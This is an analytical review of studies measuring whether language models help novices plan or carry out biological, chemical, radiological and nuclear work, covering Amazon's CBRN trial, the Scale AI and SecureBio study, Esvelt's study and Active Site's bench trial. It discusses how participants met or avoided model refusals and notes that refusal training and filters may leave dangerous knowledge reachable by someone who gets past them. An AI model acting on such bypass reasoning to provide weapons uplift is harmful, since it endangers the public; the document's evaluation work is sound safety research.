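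Keeping the rubric secret makes sense, because a list of every critical step in acquiring a weapon would be useful to an attacker. But without it, outsiders cannot tell whether a gain of 38 points reflects progress on the hardest steps or on easy ones explained in any library. The change in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio shows how much the choice of rubric can matter. Anthropic could make its results easier to assess, without revealing anything dangerous, by publishing each participant's total score or how closely two graders agree when scoring the same plan.

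Anthropic accepts the broadest objection, that writing a plan is not the same as carrying it out. It calls text-based trials imperfect proxies and says it does not know how uplift in them translates to the real world. Its eight-person laboratory pilot in 2024 found no sign of uplift, and the company has helped fund a larger one.

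## Amazon's trial across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios

The Amazon researchers who criticised Anthropic's trials also ran a much larger one with an outside firm, Nemesys Insights. They reported it in July 2026 in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In the trial, 527 people with minimal training wrote attack plans, with or without a model that Amazon had not yet released, and 67 experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model.

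The team declared "material" uplift only in the radiological scenario. The biological scenario caused the least concern. Yet almost everyone who used the model received technical instruction from it, and experts gave expert-level ratings in all four scenarios. A test of the model's output alone would therefore have flagged all four scenarios.

The verdicts are less certain than the size of the trial suggests, because they depend on a demanding rule that the team may not have followed in the radiological case, and because the team did not report which safeguards were on.

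### Creating a plan and improving one

The team invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. For three of the scenarios, participants needed at least one college-level course in a related subject but could not hold a degree in it. For the nuclear scenario, they needed no prior coursework and could have taken no more than two courses in nuclear science.

The team left out complete beginners because they could not act on a model's guidance, and experts because they might not need it. This fits the policy the trial was meant to apply, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, under which the test is whether a model gives non-experts enough help to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. But the trial therefore did not measure how much a model helps trained biologists, who had the larger gain in OpenAI's trial of GPT-4.

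Each participant joined one of three groups:

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised that plan with the model |
| Internet-only | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Did not take part |
| Model from the start | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

This design separates two effects. Generative uplift is the model's help in creating a plan, which the team measured by comparing the people who had the model from the start with everyone who worked without it on the first day. Revisionist uplift is its help in improving a plan, which the team measured by comparing each crossover participant's second version with the first. The two can differ because a model that is poor at inventing a plan may still be good at finding mistakes in one.

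The comparison for creation is sounder than the one for revision, because nobody revised a plan without the model. Any improvement on the second day therefore combines the model's help with the effects of four more hours of work and a fresh look. Extra time alone can raise scores a good deal, as the higher internet-only scores in Anthropic's longer virology trial suggest. A fourth group that revised its plans with only a search engine would have separated the model's effect from the others.

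The team also writes that people without the model had internet access "instead", but does not make clear whether people with the model could search the web too. If they could not, the trial probably understated the uplift, because it compared a model to a search engine and a real attacker would have both.

An appendix calls the trial randomised, but the description of how the groups were formed mentions only an attempt to balance participants' experience with language models.

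### How the experts rated the plans

Two technical experts and two operational experts rated each plan, and the team added raters when the experts disagreed widely. The technical experts scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage and estimated its chance of success. The operational experts estimated whether the security services would intervene and whether the practical side of each stage would work. Both panels also estimated the chance that the whole plan would succeed.

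The experts had to judge each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, so an early mistake did not remove credit for later steps, as it could under OpenAI's scoring. The team also told them not to mark a plan down for using brief bullet points if it covered the necessary steps, which should reduce the advantage of a chatbot's long and fluent text.

To keep the experts blind, staff removed remarks that revealed the use of a model before the experts saw a plan. Staff also checked that each plan was complete. If the completeness check prompted weaker participants to fill gaps, it would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

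### What counted as material uplift

Uplift counted as material only if at least one of the experts' measures passed two tests. The difference had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, and the gain had to be at least 10% of the measure's range, which is one point on an 11-point scale or 10 percentage points on an estimated probability. The same measure had to pass both tests for creating plans and again for improving them.

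Requiring a minimum gain is sensible, since a large trial can find differences that are real but too small to matter. Requiring it in both comparisons is harder to defend, because an attacker needs help either creating a plan or improving one, depending on whether they already have a draft. The team found that in at least one scenario the two effects were both statistically significant but went in opposite directions. Under the rule, a model that greatly helped people create plans would not count as giving material uplift if it failed to help others improve theirs.

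The correction makes the rule stricter still. In the chemical scenario, 45 people had the model from the start and 92 worked without it on the first day. A single comparison between groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about half a standard deviation. But the experts rated each chemical plan on about 29 measures. If the team corrected for all of them, a gain would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected, which is roughly what OpenAI's much smaller groups could detect without a correction.

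Some measures could not have shown material uplift, which required a gain of 10 percentage points. The technical experts gave biological plans written with the model's help an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon, so the gain would have been only 7 points even if they had given plans written without it no chance. The same problem affected their estimates of mass casualties in the biological scenario and of success in the nuclear one. Under this rule, a sevenfold increase in the chance of a catastrophe, from 1% to 7%, would not count as material.

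The biological and nuclear scenarios could still have passed on other measures, such as accuracy at a single stage, but neither did. This is evidence against a large, general benefit, but weaker evidence against a modest benefit or a large relative increase in a small probability.

### Results by scenario

| Scenario | Crossover, internet-only and model groups | Material uplift | Expert-level ratings | Included technical instruction |
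|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45, 47, 45 | No | 69% | 97.8% |
| Biological | 45, 45, 49 | No | 19% | 96.0% |
| Radiological | 43, 42, 35 | Yes | 68% | 96.0% |
| Nuclear | 45, 44, 46 | No | 26% | 97.0% |

The last two columns cover only work done with the model. The group sizes add up to 531, but the team reports 527 and does not explain the difference. Four people would hardly change the results, though the error is a reason to read the other figures carefully.

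In the chemical scenario, the model helped people improve the operational side of their plans but not the science. The operational gain came close to the threshold for material uplift.

The radiological result has a more serious problem. The rule requires a gain in both comparisons, but the written results mention only "significant generative uplift" in the technical ratings. The team's recommendations likewise call for investigating why the model helped people create radiological plans, and do not mention help in improving them. Either there was no gain in improving plans, in which case the radiological scenario should have failed the test, or the team left half of its main finding out of the text.

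The technical experts' estimates suggest that the model helped mainly with creating plans rather than revising them. They gave radiological plans written with the model from the start an average 28% chance of delivery, compared with 17% for plans that people had begun alone and then revised with the model, even though the revisers had ten hours in total and the others had six. Perhaps using the model from the start helped people choose a sounder approach, while people who had already committed to a worse one used it only to polish the details. The operational experts, however, rated the revised plans higher, at 28% against 21%.

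The overall verdict is also inconsistent. Under the framework, a model crosses the threshold when it exceeds all the criteria together, and the model did so in the radiological scenario. Yet an appendix summarises the trial as "below threshold overall; radiological slightly above". Amazon's policy refers to "a CBRN weapon", so on a plain reading, exceeding the criteria for one kind of weapon is enough. The framework has no rule for averaging across the four kinds.

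### Expert-level output without measured uplift

Experts gave the expert-level ratings on a four-point scale from far below expert level to beyond it. The team decided in advance that the model would exceed this criterion if at least 10% of the ratings were expert-level or higher. The model exceeded it in every scenario, with 19% to 69% of ratings at expert level or higher.

These ratings did not predict uplift. The chemical and radiological scenarios had almost the same share of expert-level ratings (69% and 68%), but the team declared material uplift in only one. It concluded that expert-level instruction is "a baseline capability, not a differentiator".

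One explanation is that people with a search engine could also find expert-level material. The trial cannot confirm this, because the experts used the four-point scale only for work done with the model. It is also unclear whether they rated plans or conversations, because the team says in one sentence that they rated plans but in another counts conversations with the model. The difference matters because an excellent explanation in a conversation does not help much if the participant misunderstands it or leaves it out of the plan.

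The figures of 96% to 98% for technical instruction are less alarming than they look, because they come from a keyword search. A conversation counted if a single reply contained both a word from a list of instructional terms, such as "steps", and one from a list of scientific terms, such as "gram", so even a cake recipe could qualify.

The team designed the search to miss as little as possible and did not report how often it flagged harmless conversations. A plan also needed only one qualifying conversation to count, and participants held 6,829 conversations with the model, about 19 for each plan written with it. The result is good evidence that the model discussed technical matters with nearly everyone, but not that its answers were correct, dangerous or hard to find elsewhere.

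Both of these measures covered only work done with the model, and both exceeded their limits in all four scenarios. When the team compared the ratings of plans written with and without the model, three of the four scenarios fell short of material uplift. Attack success rates count harmful-looking output, which was nearly universal in this trial, so a high rate does not by itself show material uplift.

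This contrast is limited because the rule for material uplift was strict. The three scenarios that did not meet it could still have involved some uplift, as the chemical one did with its operational gain.

### Thresholds drawn from historical plots

Amazon's policy concerns help that would let a non-expert succeed "reliably". To put a number on that word, the team calculated the share of known plots that had led to the use of a weapon, and the share that had caused mass casualties, for each kind of weapon except nuclear. It then compared those shares with the experts' estimates for plans written or revised with the model, using whichever panel's average was lower.

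| Scenario | Estimated chance of delivery | Historical threshold | Estimated chance of mass casualties | Historical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 55% | 11% | 3% |
| Biological | 7% | 26% | 2.6% | 4% |
| Radiological | 23% | 7% | 21% | 2% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 17% | Not rated | None |

Only the radiological plans exceeded every threshold that applied to them. They had the highest estimates, but their delivery threshold, 7%, was also by far the lowest. The chemical and nuclear plans would have passed at 7% too, and the radiological plans would have fallen far short of the chemical threshold of 55%. The method sets the lowest threshold for the weapons that past attackers found hardest to use, so a plan can look reliable simply because earlier attackers were so unsuccessful.

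Some of the thresholds are based on very few cases. The radiological figure of 7% comes from 3 plots out of 42, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 19.5%. The plans' 23% is above that range. The trial defined a mass-casualty attack as one with 100 casualties, but no radiological or biological plot in the data had caused that many. The team therefore used smaller attacks to set those thresholds, including a single radiological case with 50 casualties.

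The data for these three thresholds come from a database that Binder and Ackerman (2019) introduced in *Pick Your POICN*, when it held 517 events from 1990 to 2017. Ackerman, of Nemesys, also co-wrote the Amazon paper. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes the database's successor, which has 593 events. A base rate from these events is a poor match for one amateur's written plan, because formal groups account for 64.4% of them and individuals for 14.2%, and at least 43% of the attacks took place amid an active insurgency. The share of plots that led to an attack also varied greatly with the type of plotter. It was 9% for right-wing plotters, for example, and 61% for cults.

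Binder notes that the successor database relies entirely on public sources and that some cases come to light only years later. Abandoned plans are easier to miss than attacks, so the recorded success rates are probably too high. He also suggests that failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. A threshold based only on success rates leaves out that information.

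The experts' estimates are also on a different scale from the historical rates. For chemical plans, the technical experts put the chance of delivery and the chance of mass casualties both at 11%, which implies that almost every delivered attack would harm at least 100 people. In the historical data, 11 of 214 chemical attacks did, or about 5%. Part of the gap may exist because the imagined attackers all aimed at mass casualties and many real ones did not. The two panels also disagreed sharply. For biological plans, the technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% and the operational experts put it at 19.6%. Using the lower figure is reasonable if operational experts cannot see why the science would fail, but the choice determines the result, because 2.6% is below the 4% threshold and 19.6% is well above it.

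A historical rate has the advantage that a company cannot choose it to suit its own model, but exceeding it does not show uplift. The team published the estimated chances of success only for plans written with the model, so readers cannot tell whether the internet-only plans would have passed the same thresholds. The experts had rated both sets of plans on the same questions, and comparing the two sets of estimates would have been a better test than comparing either with past attacks.

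### What Amazon disclosed about the model and its safeguards

The team describes the system only as a pre-release frontier model. The team does not say whether the model had been trained to refuse harmful requests, whether a safety classifier screened the conversations, or whether participants could try jailbreaks. Amazon's policy calls for an evaluation of a model's maximum capabilities and a later evaluation of its safeguards, and the team does not say which one this trial was.

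The evidence conflicts on whether the model's safeguards were on during the trial. The team warns readers not to take the results as evidence that the model "is available without safeguards", which may mean that the trial used a version without them. But *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) describes a Nemesys trial of one of Amazon's Nova models, with nearly 800 participants, that also found meaningful uplift only in the radiological domain. Krishna and colleagues write that the results for the other three domains confirmed "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems", which makes sense only if those systems were on.

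This may well be the same trial, though nobody has confirmed it. The two publications share several authors, the outside firm and the main finding, and some of the 800 participants may not have produced usable plans.

Whether safeguards restricted the model matters most for biology, where the trial found no material uplift. The model may have had limited help to offer, or its safeguards may have limited what it provided. Paskov and colleagues list an ill-defined treatment among the reasons a study may fail to measure what it is meant to measure, and the treatment in this trial was a model with unknown restrictions.

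Amazon was also testing its own product. Its researchers wrote the criteria with the Nemesys experts, so the outside firm was not an independent judge of them. The team calls the criteria prespecified but cites no public registration, and outsiders cannot repeat the trial because the team did not name the model. However, Amazon published an unfavourable result and says that it acted on it. It had disclosed less in its December 2025 technical report on the Nova 2 models, which said that they remained below the critical threshold while assessments continued, but did not mention radiological uplift.

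After the trial, Amazon trained the model on adversarial examples aimed at the kinds of help the trial had identified, and updated its content moderation system. Amazon reports that the model no longer exceeded the limits in follow-up tests with the same criteria. It gives no scores for these tests and does not say how many people took part. A result only slightly above a limit would also tend to fall on a second measurement, even without these changes.

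The retest evaluated the model with its new safeguards in place. Training a model to refuse and filtering its answers can keep it from giving out dangerous information without removing that information from the model. Someone who got past both safeguards might receive much the same help as participants in the first trial did.

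## Novices answering expert biology questions: the Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang, Knight and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* in February 2026. They gave hard biology questions to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The study used public models with their safeguards in place, whereas Amazon did not disclose whether its model's safeguards were on. They estimate that these novices answered about 5% of the questions correctly with only the internet and just over 17% with models.

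The gain is large, and refusals did not prevent it, but ten people gave most of the answers. The study's best-known finding about safeguards is that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting dual-use information. That figure comes from notes participants wrote without being asked about refusals.

### Who answered the questions

The study had 57 participants in two groups. Ten had non-scientific backgrounds, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered multiple-choice and short written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could program in Python. They did longer coding tasks, usually one each, and the team randomly assigned them to work with or without models.

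*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the study a randomised trial, but only the coding tasks were randomised. Alternating the same people between the two conditions is a reasonable substitute for randomisation, because it cancels out differences in ability. But it also means that any conclusion about novices in general depends on very few people. The numbers of questions and of participants per question imply about 450 attempts, of which the ten non-scientists made nearly 400.

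The participants may also have been unusual novices. Some in both groups had experience testing language models or writing prompts, and the team describes some as expert red teamers. Such people probably get more out of a chatbot than most beginners and may be better at avoiding refusals.

Participants with models could use several at once, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it. Participants with models could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web. Participants without models had to avoid even the AI summaries in Google's search results.

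The team could not rule out cheating, but it points out that most of the people answering the written questions worked on site for an hourly wage, with no bonus for correct answers, and so had little reason to cheat. Being paid this way also gave them less reason to persist. Participants could stop if they had made no progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint, and someone who had used a chatbot on one question may have given up sooner on the next question without one. If so, some of the measured uplift reflects a difference in effort, and a determined attacker might persist without a model.

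### One result as a ratio and as a difference

The paper's abstract gives the main result as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so a success rate of 5% means odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 0.219, which corresponds to a success rate of 18%, consistent with the team's figure of "over 17%".

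The other measures in this table follow from the odds ratio if the internet-only rate was exactly 5%.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Success rate with models | 18% | 12% to 27% |
| Risk ratio | 3.6 | 2.4 to 5.3 |
| Difference | 13 points | 7 to 22 points |

When the success rate rises, the odds ratio is always larger than the risk ratio, and the gap widens as success becomes more common. If novices could answer half the questions unaided, the same odds ratio would mean a score of 81% with help, which is only 1.6 times as high.

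*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post drafted with help from an AI model, objects that the headline ratio makes it easy to miss how low absolute accuracy was. The objection is fair, since novices with models still got about five in six questions wrong. But the questions are so hard that even specialists get most of the virology ones wrong.

The team does not specify the regression behind the 4.16. It analysed participants' notes with mixed models, a kind of regression that allows for differences between people and between questions, and may have used something similar for the main result. That could explain why the adjusted rates of 5% and 17% are lower than most of the plain averages below. Such a model can estimate success on a typical question, while easier questions raise the plain average.

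| Set of tasks | Time limit | Internet only | With models | Experts without models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% on average |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 1.5 hours | | 42.2% | | 63.3% |
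| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 hours | | 27.8% | | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | | |

(The time limits for the first five sets are per question. The table leaves out two of the eight sets and any score that the team does not state as a number.)

Novices did better with models on seven of the eight sets. The largest gap was on one of three coding tasks in a set called ABC-Bench, where the averages were 77.8% with models and 16.7% without. Fifteen people attempted each task, and these averages are consistent with seven of nine people succeeding with models and one of six without, which would give a *p*-value of about 0.04. On another of the coding tasks, everyone in both groups scored zero.

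### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a person or a model troubleshoots laboratory work with viruses. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Of these, 322 remained after review, editing and trials with non-experts, and 221 of those include an image. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that the answers are not supposed to be available online. Many questions depend on tacit knowledge, which people usually acquire by doing the work.

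Zhang and colleagues used questions with 4 to 10 statements each, and an answer was correct only if it selected every true statement and no false one. A random guess on a four-statement question would be right one time in 16, or about 6%. The internet-only novices scored 5.1%, roughly three correct answers in 60, so they may have done little better than guessing. This low baseline helps explain the large ratio.

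Participants with models also did better at every checkpoint on a measure that gives partial credit, so the all-or-nothing scoring did not create the gain.

Novices with models scored 27.7% on this test, compared with 22.2% for expert virologists without models. Assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The study did not test experts with models, so it cannot show how the two groups would compare with the same tools.

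The novices' lead is also uncertain. If they answered about 60 virology questions with models, a rough 95% interval for their score runs from 18% to 40%, which includes the experts' 22%. The intervals also include the experts' scores on the pathogen test, where the novices led, and on the molecular biology test, where the experts led. The study therefore doesn't show that assisted novices are better than experts. Even so, a score near the experts' is striking for people who got about 5% without models.

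### Why models did better without the novices

On most of the question sets, the best model alone scored higher than novices using models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the virology test, about double the assisted novices' score. Those models are newer than most or all of those the novices used, so the gap overstates how much involving people lowered scores. But the older models also scored much higher than assisted novices on the molecular biology test (49.2% against 25.3%).

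The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which the novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. The team suggests that working back and forth with a model helps most on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is weak, because the novices' score is consistent with 5 correct answers out of 18, and a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted in full online.

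A novice who copied a good model's answer would match its score, so the participants must sometimes have rejected correct answers, chosen a weaker model or asked poor questions. About 83% of them mentioned checking a model's output in their notes, and about half wrote that they were unsure which model to believe. One participant found that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other on a virology question and had to research the point elsewhere. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

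The trial may therefore understate what novices could get from the same models with better habits. That does not make blind trust a good strategy outside a test, because a confident mistake that loses one mark on a test could ruin weeks of work in a laboratory. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident participants without models.

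### Where the 89.6% comes from

After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph of reflections. The team suggested topics, such as where participants had got stuck and when a model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but did not mention refusals or ask whether safeguards had got in their way.

A language model then labelled the notes. One label, "jailbreak difficulty", was for reports of struggling with safety filters, refusals or similar guardrails. The model applied it to 10.4% of the people who wrote notes. The 89.6% is everyone else, including people who met a refusal but did not mention it, people who met none, and people who wrote about something else.

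In its results, the team writes that these participants gave "no indication of difficulty". In the abstract, it writes that they reported little difficulty, and Scale AI writes in its summary of the study that nearly 90% indicated no meaningful barriers. The abstract and the summary both describe participants who didn't mention difficulty as having said they had little or none.

The team may have calculated the percentage by counting a person once for each set of tasks, rather than once overall. The percentage fits 69 out of 77, but only 57 people took part, and some of them never had access to a model.

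The label "LLM refusal" in the same analysis is another reason for doubt. It appears at least once for 24.7% of those with models and 22.1% of those without, although the second group had no model that could refuse. Either the label has another meaning, which the team left out of its list of definitions, or the software misapplied it.

Better evidence should exist, because the team's tool logged every query except those to Deep Research. Those logs would show how often the safeguards caused a refusal and whether participants then rephrased the question or switched models.

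Even if the 89.6% figure is accurate, it applies only to requests like those in the study. Participants were answering test questions, many of which resemble what a working biologist might ask, and nobody was asking for help with an attack. *Novice Uplift?* argues that only the longest task was sensitive enough to trigger safeguards, so a lack of obstacles in the other tasks is unsurprising.

That conclusion goes too far. In SecureBio's own tests, Claude Opus 4 and a later OpenAI model refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in the pathogen and molecular biology sets. But few participants used Opus 4, so most of them rarely or never faced one of the strictest models. Letting participants choose among several models is realistic, because a real attacker could also choose a more permissive one, but it means the finding provides little evidence about any one developer's safeguards.

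The uplift itself is stronger evidence. Despite any refusals, the models helped novices answer many more questions, so the safeguards of mid-2025 did not block most of the help available on these tasks. How much the safeguards did block is unknown, because the study had no group using helpful-only models. The gain from unrestricted models could be about the same or considerably larger.

Zhang and colleagues also write that refusals are often less effective than plausible but wrong answers, because a refusal prompts a determined user to look elsewhere. They did not test this, since no group received deliberately misleading answers. Giving wrong answers would also mislead legitimate virologists who asked the same questions.

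Safeguards have changed since the study. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that versions of the model with full safeguards consistently refused one especially sensitive task.

### The longest task and the limits of questions

Long-Form Virology, which gave participants up to 13 hours, came closest to the projects that worry biosecurity researchers. It was also the only set on which models did not help. The 15 people who attempted it averaged 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

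The team offers a plausible explanation. It gave every participant the key scientific paper at the start, so nobody needed help finding it and the task became an exercise in reading it. The models working alone did not receive the paper and had to find suitable sources themselves.

The team also left a required instruction out of the final part, which it scored on seven criteria instead of ten. Two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of the requests, and the team scored each refusal as zero. These problems make the result hard to interpret, so the most demanding test does not support the claim of broad uplift.

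A more basic objection is that participants only answered questions, whereas a real project requires many correct decisions in a row. Suppose someone had to solve five problems as hard as those in the virology test, each at the first attempt. At the assisted novices' success rate of 27.7%, the chance of solving all five would be about 1 in 600. At the internet-only rate of 5.1%, it would be about 1 in 3 million. The first chance is thousands of times the second, but both are small. Neither figure is a forecast, because real people can retry, take advice and learn from failures. But the example shows that a ratio measured on single questions is a poor guide to the ratio for a whole project.

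*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines this gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge the gap, and call the effect of models in a physical laboratory "an urgent open question". Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial in a physical laboratory, where models gave novices no statistically significant advantage in completing the core tasks.

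Some researchers think laboratory work is a weaker barrier than critics assume. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. They write for SecureBio, but they are not replying to criticism of this study. *From Protocol to Pipette* raises the possibility that a novice could design an experiment with a model and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. In that case, the ability to answer questions would matter much more. The Scale AI and SecureBio study did not test this, and its participants often got even single questions wrong.

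### When trained biologists trusted a wrong answer

Deferring to a model helps when the model is usually right. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) tested a case where the model was wrong. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who had also worked on the university's classroom exercise, knew that a 299-page report on a new kind of biological threat was about to appear. Before it did, he asked 12 people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the report, to predict what would happen if someone created and released the organism in question.

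Participants were randomly assigned to an hour with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web (ten people) or the web alone (two people). Esvelt used a released version of the model and describes no change to its safeguards.

The people with Claude averaged 28.5 points out of 100, and the two without it averaged 43.5. A 2010 magazine article, graded the same way, scored 36. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and a group of two was too small for the comparison to be very informative. The study therefore does not show that Claude made biologists worse at foreseeing the threat.

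The conversations are more useful than the averages. Claude often said the organism could not grow, and most participants accepted this and overlooked the reasons it might. The mistake was understandable, since all 43 people who wrote the report and a related article had at first been sceptical of the danger. Hindustan Times quotes Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University, on the general problem that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

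Esvelt then questioned the model himself, trying not to reveal anything that would earn points. He asked it for examples and asked it to reconsider its answers, whether or not they were right. The model's summary scored 80.2. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, scored about 5 under similar questioning.

Esvelt concluded that a model may be able to explain a new threat to someone who already knows about it before it can explain it to an expert who does not. This fits what Gopal and colleagues found, since their altered Llama 2 could supply every fact their participants had missed once the team knew what to ask. But Esvelt acknowledges that he may have unintentionally given hints, and that he could steer away from irrelevant topics when the participants could not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the grading, including grading its own summary, so the score of 80.2 may be too high.

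## Novices at the laboratory bench: the Active Site trial and its pilots

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest published bench trial in the summer of 2025, when 153 novices spent eight weeks on harmless stand-in tasks. Novices with models completed the main sequence of tasks 5.2% of the time, compared with 6.6% for those with only the internet. But the models seemed to help with parts of the work, most clearly with growing cells.

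*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reported these results in February 2026. That November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans showed from the participants' chats and notebooks that the models had often given wrong advice (*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The low success rates therefore reflect the models' mistakes as well as the novices' lack of hands-on skill, and newer models may not make the same mistakes.

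### The pilots

The Active Site team describes earlier studies of hands-on work as rare and either very small or short. It cites three, by Anthropic, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the UK's AI Security Institute.

Anthropic's eight-person pilot found no sign of uplift, but with so few people it was unlikely to detect any. If Anthropic split them into two groups of four, the only statistically significant result in the model's favour would have been all four people succeeding with the model and all four failing without it. A model that raised the chance of success from 20% to 60% would produce that result only about 5% of the time. A test of this size can show whether such a study is practical, but its null result provides almost no evidence about uplift.

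*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes the Los Alamos pilot. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology had two attempts at a three-day task, making bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five of them, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's o1 through ChatGPT as well as the internet. The paper does not describe any change to the model's safeguards.

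On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. That is a difference of 40 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −16 to +73 points. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. (The paper also says that only one more person in the internet-only group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make that total two.)

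An expert helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by working on a prompt with them. This may have narrowed the gap between the groups, and nobody knows how many people would have finished without the expert. The team says its results are consistent with uplift but too few to measure it.

The team's observations are more useful than its success rates. In early runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which they found distracting. Its instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. Using o1 seemed to solve that problem, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

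The Los Alamos team recommended choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without a model, because a trial cannot detect uplift if most people succeed unaided. It also recommended dividing the task into segments that people could attempt even after failing an earlier one. Active Site's trial shows the risk in the first recommendation, since its tasks were so hard that hardly anyone in either group finished. The trial also did not follow the second recommendation, because participants had to succeed at one core task before they could start another.

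### Eight weeks without instructions

Active Site recruited its participants in the Boston area. Most were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but half were in biological fields and many knew some biology, unlike the English and film graduates who answered most of the questions in the Scale AI and SecureBio study.

The Active Site trial randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. It ran for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all.

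The five tasks imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in pipetting (measuring out tiny amounts of liquid). The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA into small rings called plasmids) and virus production. The last task was RNA quantification (measuring the amount of RNA, a genetic molecule, in a sample). The virus was harmless and could not multiply by itself.

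Staff gave safety training but no technical help. Each task had a goal but no set method, so participants had to find a protocol, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as many times as they liked.

All participants received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. Active Site then blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, for the internet-only group, and blocked email and messaging for both groups. Four people in the internet-only group later reported occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

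The team registered its main measure before the work began. Two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed those from both groups, so the assessors did not know who had used a model. The team lowered the standard for virus production to a fifth of the original after the trial, but before it learned who was in which group. It said the small amounts of material it had supplied made the original standard unrealistic.

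### Which safeguards were on

Participants could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. All the models ran without safety classifiers.

The team does not say whether the models kept their refusal training. They probably did, because the team lists the companies' ordinary models and describes no change except adding new ones as the companies released them. If so, the trial did not test helpful-only models.

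Refusals are still unlikely to explain much of the result. The materials were harmless, the techniques are common in ordinary research, and the team pointed to inaccurate answers when it explained what went wrong. The same models, with their refusal training intact, might help an attacker much less with a dangerous virus, so in this respect the trial may overstate the help available without a jailbreak.

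### Success rates

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |
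| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |

The last row is the main result. Four people with models and five without completed all three core tasks. One more success with models would have made the two rates almost equal, so the slightly lower rate is no evidence that models made people worse at the tasks. The interval is so wide that models could have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three quarters.

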